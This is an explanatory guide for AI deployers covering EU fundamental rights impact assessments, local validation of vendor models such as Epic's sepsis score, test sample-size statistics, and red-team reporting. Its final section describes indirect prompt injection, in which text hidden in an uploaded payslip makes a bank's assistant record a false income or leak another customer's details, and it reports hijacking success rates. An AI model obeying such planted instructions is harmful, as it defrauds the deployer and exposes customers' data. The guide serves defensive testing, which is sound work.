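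The intended-use statement should already cover most of the first three, so the bank can copy them into the assessment. If the two records disagree, the bank has found either a mistake or an unapproved use. For instance, the assessment might cover only online applicants when branches have also begun using the score.

Apart from oversight, nothing in the list explicitly requires measures to prevent harm, and the last element concerns what happens once harm has occurred. The deployer doesn't have to consult the people affected or rate how serious the risks are. Article 27 also sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the bank could identify a grave risk of discrimination, notify the national regulator and go ahead without breaching the article, although anti-discrimination law might well stop it. CECU describes the exercise as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting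 a completed template.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, either its own or the provider's. The provider's assessment may help with the specific risks, but the bank would have to write the parts about which officers review refusals and how it handles complaints, because the provider won't know those details.

The deployer must also update the assessment when it "considers" that an element has changed. This duty depends on the deployer noticing changes, so it should check whether the assessment is still current at every new release and on the review date in its intended-use statement.

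### The Commission's draft template

The Commission published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the six elements and guides deployers through them with questions. The Commission's AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need an assessment, when they need it and how their duty relates to the provider's.

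The public can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. This seems a better way to find unclear questions than asking lawyers to read them. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it for the assessment and for notifying the regulator, and can complete it through an automated online tool.

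Deployers probably need a template to help with the impact assessment. The EU's fundamental rights agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts and concluded that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights (FRA, 2025). A template can make sure that a bank writes something about recent immigrants with short credit histories, but it doesn't measure how often the score is wrong about them.

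*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers more guidance for organisations that want it before the template is final. It divides the work into five phases, comes with a questionnaire, and is aimed mainly at public authorities.

### Data protection assessments and Canada's questionnaire

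The bank will probably also have to write a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires one where processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The two assessments overlap, since both describe the system, the people affected and the risks to them.

Under the original Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" a data protection assessment that already meets some of the article's requirements. Under the amending text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the deployer may instead cross-reference the data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts, so the bank does not have to describe its data sources twice.

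EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights and human-rights groups that opposed the amendments, accepts that cross-references cause no problem where the earlier document actually covers the same issue. But the groups worry that deployers will just assert that it does. They argue that a good data protection assessment should look at all fundamental rights, but that in practice most organisations concentrate on data security. Some harms also have little to do with personal data. If the bank stops taking loan applications in branches because it now has an online score, people who can't use the website lose access to credit, even if the bank handles everyone else's data carefully.

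The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form, begins with a shared description of the project, then spends about forty of its 64 pages on data protection and five on fundamental rights. Page counts exaggerate the imbalance, since the deployer fills in the fundamental rights tables again for each right at stake. But someone working through the form in order would reach those five pages last and would probably be tired by then. The data protection part also has an entry for the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses. Article 27 doesn't require these opinions, so a deployer that has collected them should carry them over to the fundamental rights part.

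The Canadian federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire for departments that use automated systems in administrative decisions. Answers that indicate risk add points, and mitigation measures can reduce the total. The final score places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

Linking the result to specific safeguards is an advantage over Article 27, under which a deployer's findings have no automatic consequences. A score is also easy to compare across departments. But the total combines answers about different things, so it can stay low despite one alarming answer if the others are reassuring.

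### Rating harms one right at a time

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method designed to avoid that problem. It is an expert note for researchers who apply for EU funding, not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, points out that the note is dated May 2026 but its web sources were consulted in early 2024, and that it doesn't mention the 2026 amendments. The rating method doesn't depend on those amendments.

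According to Rijo, the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the chance of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its gravity and the difficulty of undoing it. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* sets out similar steps in a series of tables. Probability and exposure (the share or number of people the harm could reach) determine the likelihood, while gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm determine the severity. Likelihood and severity together determine the overall risk level for that right. The method produces no numerical score, and the assessor does not average across rights.

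Suppose the bank finds that its score often leads it to refuse recent immigrants who would have repaid. It rates the risk to non-discrimination as very high and the risks to four other rights as low. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), the average would be (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 1.6, between low and medium. A board that saw only this average would have no reason to ask about immigrants.

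The bank could also lower the average by being more thorough. The annex to Mantelero's note gives examples of AI's effects under 35 articles of the Charter. If the bank rated one right under each article and found 34 of them low, the average would drop to 38 ÷ 35, or about 1.1, though nothing would have changed for the people it refused.

Apart from the dilution, averaging the levels is meaningless because they are ranks, and the step from low to medium may not be the same size as the step from high to very high. Averaging also lets a low risk to one right offset a very high risk to another. The bank's excellent record on privacy does not help someone it wrongly refuses a loan.

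A board with forty AI systems will still want a way to decide which to look at first. It could sort them by their highest rating and name the right that rating concerns. This would treat a system with one very high rating the same as a system with five, so each system's full list of ratings should stay attached.

Other methods also combine questions with ratings. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) pairs a questionnaire with a matrix and tries the combination on a lending system called LoanLens. In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Deployers under Article 27 will have to submit the Commission's template whichever method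 they use, but they can keep their ratings as a record of how they reached their answers.

Rating each right separately can still hide a grave harm within a single right. Likelihood depends partly on exposure, so if only a few dozen of the bank's applicants each year are recent immigrants, the likelihood may come out low and pull down the overall level for non-discrimination, even if the score led the bank to wrongly refuse nearly all of them. The bank can avoid this by rating that group separately and recording the gravity of the harm next to the combined level. To do this accurately, it needs to know the score's error rate for that group.

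## Test results on local data and edge cases

In the lending example, the vendor's overall accuracy figure doesn't show how often the credit score leads the bank to wrongly refuse recent immigrants, and even the overall figure may not hold at this bank. The bank's applicants may differ from the people in the vendor's tests, and the bank may use a different cut-off or care more about a different kind of mistake. Neither the EU's nor Colorado's law requires a deployer to check, so the practices below come from research and voluntary guidance. The example limits are inferences.

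### A sepsis score in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

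Researchers at the University of Michigan compared a sepsis prediction model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

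In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. By that standard, a model can do well by flagging patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis and its onset differently. A hospital could therefore have understood Epic's figure correctly and still learned little about whether the alerts would help its doctors.

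The Michigan result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the same model and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the results (99.7%) came from real differences rather than chance.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the old version at every site. All four health systems had first tuned the model on data from their own past patients, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning.

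This time the vendor's AUC was about right, but a hospital still couldn't use it to decide where to set the alert. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and it couldn't have known this from the AUC.

The 60% figure excludes patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because scores that early are unreliable. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. At Michigan, the alerts would therefore have caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

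The result also depends on how the tester counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, at three hospitals in the Boston area. Counting each hospitalisation once gave an AUC of 0.86, while judging the predictions hour by hour gave 0.62. Also muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53.

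Counting by hospitalisation uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. False alerts earlier in a sepsis patient's stay therefore don't count. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, leaving little time for false alerts. The hourly method measures whether a patient with a high recent score became septic in the next eight hours. Muting alerts made the results worse, probably because an early false alert can silence a later true one.

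The relevant figure depends on how the system is used. The 0.86 is of some use to a ward that wants a watch list for the whole stay. The hourly results, which showed 24 false alerts for every true one, matter more to nurses who must respond to each alert.

Many hospitals have had no local test results. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Among those users, 61% had tested for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that these tests used the hospitals' own data, and that hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to run them. Hospitals that buy a model seem to need the tests more, because they know less about it. Hospitals now test a larger share of their models than they did in 2023, but survey answers can't show how good the tests are.

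### Finding edge cases and setting pass limits

A deployer can find edge cases by reviewing past incidents, interviewing staff, searching its data for rare types of input, considering the groups in its impact assessment, and reading the vendor's list of conditions in which the system should not be used. The table applies these methods to a fictional hospital that uses the surgical risk score. Each finding becomes a slice, which is a defined subset of cases with its own results and pass limit.

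| Where the hospital looked | What it found | Slice | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | The software scored a patient from last year's blood test | Latest blood test more than 30 days old | Software withholds the score in all 299 test cases |
| Staff interviews | Emergency patients reach theatre before their results | Emergency admissions with a blood result missing | Flags at least 85% of patients who later died or had a major complication |
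| Rare input types | Another hospital records results in different units | Patients transferred from that hospital | No unit errors in 299 test cases |
| Affected groups | The vendor recalibrated scores for elderly patients | Patients over 80 | Flags at least 85%, as above |
| Vendor's exclusions | The instructions exclude children | Patients under 18 | Software withholds the score in all 299 test cases |

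The hospital tests whether the software withholds the score for patients the vendor excludes, such as children, because the vendor has already warned that their scores would be unreliable. Each slice also needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. "Complicated patients" is too vague because surgeons would disagree about which patients to include.

The pass limit has to be set for a specific measure, since a model can do well on one measure and badly on another for the same group. In the Boston data, the model's AUC was highest for patients under 34 (0.87) and lowest for those over 69 (0.75). But at the alert threshold the researchers used, it caught 67% of sepsis cases among the older patients and only 35% among the younger ones. A hospital concerned mainly with missed cases would have focused on the wrong group if it had compared only AUCs.

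The hospital should set its limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone who has just seen a 4% failure rate may easily decide that 5% was always acceptable. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends choosing the risks, the amount of testing and the limits at the start. So does the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide to testing applications built on large language models (LLMs) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. The Starter Kit gives no universal limit, because a medical tool and a customer-service chatbot need different ones.

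The hospital can sensibly start with the impact assessment when setting limits, because a slice in which mistakes could kill someone needs a stricter limit. It can also compare the system with the process it replaces. If anaesthetists working without the score already recognise 90% of the patients who later develop complications, the 85% in the table is too low. The hospital should also write down what it will do if a slice fails. It could exclude those patients in its intended-use statement, require a second doctor to review them, or wait for a fix from the vendor.

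Testers will sometimes notice that the system performs badly on a subset of cases that nobody had planned to examine. They should record the result, but they need new cases to confirm it, because someone who looks at enough subsets will eventually find one that looks bad by chance. Results from deliberate attacks belong in the red-team report.

### Where the test cases come from

Finding suitable cases is often the hardest part of testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes a Singapore project that paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and an anti-money-laundering assistant. Thirteen of the 17 organisations had trouble finding or generating relevant test data. Public benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems, were rarely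 useful except for checking whether an application produced offensive or unsafe content.

Changi General Hospital had past patient records, but experts had to re-annotate them before anyone could use them for automated tests. The testers of the anti-money-laundering assistant corrupted 100 ordinary queries, for example by removing values or inserting numerical and logical errors. For Changi Airport's chatbot, a testing firm created imaginary travellers with help from the business, then used a language model to write many questions for them to ask.

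Artificial cases are useful for finding failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen in practice, because someone chose the cases. If an airport chatbot fails on 10% of artificial questions, its failure rate on real questions may be much higher or lower. The test record should therefore list results for artificial and real cases separately.

Most testers in the pilot ran only a few hundred cases, partly because deciding what to test took much of the time. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which is manageable for a hospital or bank. AI Verify Foundation didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how such testing goes in practice but not of whether it made anything safer. Singapore has continued the project since July 2025 as an open-ended scheme, described in the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

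A good way to test a system that makes predictions is to run it on live cases while hiding the output from staff, as the Boston hospitals did. Staff who see alerts may act on them and change the outcomes that the tester wants to measure. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts in their study may have prompted doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Because these orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, they would have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues would have preferred a silent test, but the hospitals they studied already depended on the alerts.

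The bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid, but it will never know whether those it refused would have done so. It can still test the score on loans its officers granted before it had the score. Say that 40 recent immigrants received such loans and repaid them, and that the bank would have refused 12 of them had it used the score. That is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45% (calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). If the equivalent figure for other customers is 8%, these 40 cases are enough to reveal a serious problem. The real figure for immigrants could be higher, since the officers had probably turned away those with the least credit history.

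If the score had accepted all 40, the bank could have concluded only that the wrongful refusal rate was probably below about 7%, because a sample that small can reveal a large problem but can't rule out a modest one.

### How many tests are enough

Take a system that fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it passes one randomly chosen test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

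(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 299 tests in a row just under 5% of the time. Passing all 299 therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Independent tests, no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
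| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are fine for finding common failures, but a system that fails one time in 20 could still get through 50 prompts without failing. The guide also repeats the pilot report's mistaken estimate that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. The formula gives about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of turning up at least one failure.

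To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the deployer needs 299 tests with no failures or 473 with at most one. The deployer has to choose between these plans before testing, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the results look good will eventually pass a bad system. If the vendor fixes a failure, the deployer should test the fix on new cases as well as the old ones.

Requiring zero failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time is well within a 1% limit, but it would pass all 299 tests only about 22% of the time. To avoid rejecting such systems, a deployer needs to run more tests and allow a few failures.

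Rare slices need many more cases if the deployer samples at random. If patients transferred from the other hospital are 2% of all patients, the tester would need about 14,950 random patients (299 ÷ 0.02) to expect 299 transfers. Searching for transferred patients and sampling from them directly takes much less work, but the hospital must then weight the results to get an overall rate. If the software fails for 5% of transferred patients and 1% of everyone else, the overall rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%. That figure alone doesn't reveal that the failure rate is five times higher for transferred patients.

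The relevant sample size for measuring missed cases is the number of patients who had the condition. Tuttle and colleagues had 7,647 hospitalisations of people under 34, but only 54 involved sepsis, and the model caught 19 of them. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent, which near-copies are not. Say a tester writes 30 loan applications and makes ten versions of each by changing the name and a few details. If the system scores one version badly, it will probably score the others badly too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation within groups. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 tests count as about 81 independent ones. If there are no failures, the results then support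 a failure rate below about 3.7%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent tests would support.

The tester can't estimate that correlation from a run without failures. A cautious deployer would count only the 30 original applications, which weakens the claim to "below about 10%". Similarly, when software scores a patient every 15 minutes, a hundred scores for one patient are far less informative than one score for each of a hundred patients.

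Testing more slices raises the chance of a false pass. If 20 slices all have a true failure rate of exactly 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show no failures in 299 tests per slice. Where a mistake could be fatal, the deployer should ask for more than 95% confidence.

### What goes in a test record

The record should let someone else repeat the test and understand what the result covers. The example below uses the Boston sepsis study.

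| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Epic Sepsis Model version 2, without local tuning |
| Settings | Alert at 25 or above; output hidden from staff; no muting |
| Data source | Emergency and inpatient stays at three hospitals, after excluding 206 with late or missing scores |
| Sample size | 31,951 stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis |
| Scoring method | Highest score in the eight hours before sepsis; highest score of the whole stay for other patients |
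| Result and interval | AUC 0.86 (0.85 to 0.87) |
| Failures | No alert in the eight hours before onset in 38% of sepsis cases; about six false alerts for each true one |
| Date | Patients from 16 August to 31 October 2024 |
| Tester | Researchers mainly from Tufts Medical Center |

Without the scoring method, a reader couldn't tell whether the 0.86 was comparable with another hospital's 0.62. The interval also needs a label. The paper calls it an interquartile range, which would cover the middle half of the values, but its methods section describes confidence intervals.

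A deployer should also record the pass limit, the date it set that limit, and a list of the individual failures. The vendor can't fix failures from a count alone, and staff will need the cases to check whether a fix worked. The entry for the tester should mention any stake the tester has in the result, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date.

### Testing systems built on language models

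Official guidance on testing language models is new and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the EU, builds on that draft. The guide is for outside testers who use existing tests and does not cover how to build new ones.

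NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what a deployer needs because it gives organisations a four-stage method for designing tests around their own goals. It also covers other kinds of AI. It is a draft, and the comment period ended on 6 October.

Language models can give different answers to the same question. If an assistant gets a question wrong one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, and five runs will reveal it about two times in three. IMDA recommends repeating at least a representative part of the test. The record should give both the average failure rate and the share of questions that failed at least once. Repeated runs aren't independent tests, so 100 questions asked five times give less information than 500 different questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, propose statistical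 models that also estimate how hard each question is. NIST tried the approach on 22 language models and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

Testers often use another language model to grade answers, because a person can read a few hundred summaries but not 15,000. In Singapore's pilot, 14 testers did so. According to IMDA, such graders can be inconsistent and may give longer answers higher grades. The international guide treats checking a representative sample of automated grades against human judgement as one of the most important steps.

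Grading mistakes weaken the statistics. If the grader notices only 80% of failures, 299 tests with no failures found support a failure rate below 1.25% rather than below 1%. Measuring the grader's detection rate requires many answers known to be wrong, because a random sample of 50 answers might include only one failure, or none.

The grader must also check for the errors that matter most. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps. A general quality score might give that number no more weight than any other fact, even though the error could make the whole summary useless. At Changi General Hospital, the testers used ordinary code to check the extracted facts and the recommendation that followed from them separately, which made them less dependent on a language model as grader.

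A model may also do well on a public benchmark because the questions were in its training data and it memorised the answers. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A deployer's private test cases offer similar protection, as long as its contract stops the vendor from training on them. If a vendor tunes the system on the deployer's old records, the test cases should come from a later period.

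Vendors may also change the model behind an online service without changing its name. The deployer should ask for a fixed version or for notice of changes, and keep a private set of test cases to rerun after each release and at regular intervals. It should run the set several times at the start to learn how many answers change by chance. If two or three answers usually change, but 12 cases that passed in March fail in June with the same deployer settings, the March results probably no longer describe the system in use.

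## Red-team reports

Fixed test cases reveal only the failures that someone thought to test for. For example, a bank can run 300 genuine payslips through a system that reads them and count the misread incomes, but this won't show how the system handles a forged payslip from an applicant who wants a bigger loan than he can afford. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The red-team report records the search, what it found and what the deployer did about it. Neither the EU's nor Colorado's law requires a red-team report, so the contents below come from research, voluntary guidance and inference.

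Suppose the bank from the lending example adds an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the documents that loan applicants upload, enters their income in the application, looks up their accounts and drafts emails for a loan officer to send. The credit score then uses the recorded income.

The model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's documents as one body of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Text in a payslip can therefore act as an instruction, for example to record a higher income or to put another customer's details in an email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this "agent hijacking", a type of indirect prompt injection.

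### Edge-case tests, penetration tests and audits

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, red-teaming has a less clear meaning in AI than in cybersecurity. Many people think of an AI red team as a group that tries to make a language model produce unwanted outputs. That definition would be too narrow for the bank, because a false income is a greater risk to it than a rude email.

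An edge-case test runs fixed cases against a pass limit and produces a failure rate, while red-teamers change their approach as they learn about the system. An ISO/IEC proposal for a testing standard similarly distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which has a predefined target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation makes this distinction less clear. Software that sends the same 5,000 attacks to every release is closer to an edge-case test, even if the vendor sells it as red-teaming.

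In a penetration test, testers look for ways into the computer system around the model. They might try to break into the server that stores the payslips or steal an officer's password. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends combining penetration testing with red-teaming, because the tools an assistant connects to can have ordinary security holes.

An audit checks whether the bank followed the rules that apply to it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks. The red-teaming check is whether anyone conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities, so an organisation could probably pass it with one afternoon of poor testing.

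### What a finding proves

One successful attack proves that a failure is possible in the version tested. Like an artificial test case, it can't show how often the failure will happen, and nobody knows how many real attackers will try.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to hijack agents built on 22 models, causing more than 60,000 policy violations. That is about 3% of attempts, but the rate depends partly on which attacks the contestants chose. If they had reused their best attacks more often, it would have been higher for the same agents.

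A report can give the success rate of a particular attack, such as 7 successes in 20 attempts. OWASP asks for such rates, which measure how reliably the attack works for someone who already has it.

That person may be able to try again. CAISI tested attacks with five different harmful goals, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have failed much more consistently than others. The bank should therefore find out whether an applicant could upload 25 versions of a payslip without anyone noticing.

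The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a lack of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Specialists working for two weeks and an intern working for two hours could both report "no critical findings", and a reader can't tell which happened unless the red-team report records who did the testing and how long they spent.

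### How much the result depends on the testers

CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, against known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had a red team develop new attacks for that model using some of the test tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A deployer that tests only with published attacks can still overestimate how well its system resists new ones.

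*ASTRA* (2025) reports a similar jump, from 22% to over 90%, against one team's software assistant after the attackers redesigned their automated method between rounds. This comparison is less reliable than CAISI's because the attackers had to match anonymous opponents across rounds by the wording of their refusals, and the assistant's defences may also have changed.

The instructions given to testers also matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some exercises lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks, and the instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words.

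The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave them to the same attacking model. It attacked five other set-ups, one of which also used that model as the target. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

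The result for worked examples is weaker than the result for type of harm. Each of the five original sets either had examples or didn't, so another difference between the texts could explain the result. The researchers deliberately varied the type of harm, but they used only three types, and the attackers were AI models rather than people.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions given to the testers. That is reasonable for comparing two exercises, but proof that a system leaked customer data is valid whatever the instructions were.

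When enough people attack a model, somebody usually succeeds. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants, who found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. These studies mostly varied the attacks, the instructions or the number of attempts, so there is less evidence on the effect of working time alone, and nobody can tell the bank how many hours of red-teaming are enough.

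### What the report should contain

The table shows extracts from a report on the invented bank's assistant.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release 2.3, with the bank's own prompts, upload filter and settings of 5 June 2028 |
| Connected tools and data | Reads customer accounts; writes the income field; drafts emails but cannot send them |
| Who might cause harm, and how | A dishonest applicant alters a payslip; a third party gives honest applicants a doctored document; a loan officer pushes an application through |
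| Out of scope | The vendor's servers; handwritten documents |
| Testers | Two specialists from an outside firm and one loan officer, none of whom built the assistant |
| Access and effort | Testers saw the prompts and logs but not the model's internals; 90 hours over two weeks; 640 documents |
| Finding 4 | Text in a payslip made the assistant record a false income in 7 of 20 attempts; high severity |
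| Fix | Software compares the income with salary deposits and sends mismatches to an officer |
| Retest | The original attack failed 20 times out of 20; in 12 more hours, testers got a false income through for an applicant whose salary goes to another bank |
| Accepted risk | Head of consumer lending accepts the remaining risk until 1 December 2028, provided an officer checks those applicants' payslips by hand |

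OWASP advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in live use, and to send attacks through the same filters. For the bank, this means uploading a doctored payslip as an applicant would. Pasting the payslip's text into a chat window would skip the software that scans and converts documents, and that software might block the attack or make it easier. Testers can work on a copy of the system filled with invented customer records, as long as its permissions match those of the live system.

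NIST (2025) provides a shared vocabulary for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. For high-risk deployments, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording whether the imagined attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools are available, whether testers may deceive staff, and what counts as success. The third party in the table is easy to overlook, but an honest applicant may upload a document that somebody else prepared, so screening out dishonest customers is not enough to protect the bank.

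The bank and the testers should agree on the scope before testing starts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends borrowing cybersecurity's "rules of engagement", which set the scope, threats, rules and legal terms in advance. OWASP says testers should also report untested areas as findings. Since nobody tested the system on handwritten documents, the bank could have an officer read them until someone does.

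OWASP also says that a team needs expertise in both AI and attacking computer systems. The loan officer adds knowledge that the specialists lack, such as which checks her colleagues skip when they are busy. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, found that teams had little contact with users, although one interviewee's organisation had placed some users among its professional testers. Like any test record, the report should also state the testers' stake in the result. For example, a firm that sells upload filters has a reason to find problems that a filter would solve.

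There is no agreed scale for severity. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that testers may call a single harmful output critical in one report and dismiss repeated manipulation as a quality issue in another. It suggests weighing, among other things, how capable the attacker must be, how reliably the attack works, what the system is authorized to do, whether anyone can undo the result, and whether a human would catch it.

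Averaging the success rates of different attacks can hide the most serious finding, as it would in the impact assessment. For example, testers might get the assistant to draft a rude email in 18 of 20 attempts and to reveal another customer's balance in one of 20, but revealing the balance is more serious. CAISI's 57% was an average of this kind, covering both sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program.

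As with edge-case tests, a retest needs new cases, or the bank may only learn that it has blocked one particular payslip. OWASP warns that a control that exists only in the prompt isn't enforced against this kind of attack, so the bank can't rely on adding a line that tells the assistant to ignore instructions in documents.

Some fixes are easier to verify, such as having the bank's software give the assistant access only to the current applicant's account. Testers can bypass the model and send requests for other accounts straight to the software. If the software refuses them all, no wording in a payslip can get the assistant into another account by that route. Those refusals are much better evidence than a long run of failed attacks on the model.

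Some risk will usually remain. As *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out, a red-team report can reveal unsafe behaviour, but somebody still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The report should name that person, and the record of decision rights should show that they had the authority to make that decision.

### What the provider's report can and can't cover

Model developers often red-team their models and describe the results at release. The bank can use these reports to choose a model. In the competition that CAISI analysed, models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them, and more capable models weren't always more secure.

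A weakness in a provider's report is more likely to apply to the bank than a strength. CAISI's red team designed its attacks for a simulated office workspace, and they also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings. If a provider reports that text in documents can hijack its model, the bank should assume that the same is true of its assistant. If the provider reports that the model resisted nearly every attack, the bank still has to test what the provider has never seen:

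- **Prompts:** whether an instruction the bank wrote for ordinary cases gives an attacker an opening.
- **Documents:** whether attacks get through by each route the bank accepts, and whether a document stays available to the assistant after staff delete it.
- **Tool permissions:** whether the assistant can reach other customers' accounts or change fields it should only read.
- **Users:** what an applicant can achieve by trying repeatedly or over a long conversation. OWASP warns that a system that resists a single message may give way later.
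- **Staff procedures:** whether officers catch a false income when a file is marked urgent or they have already approved 60 that day.

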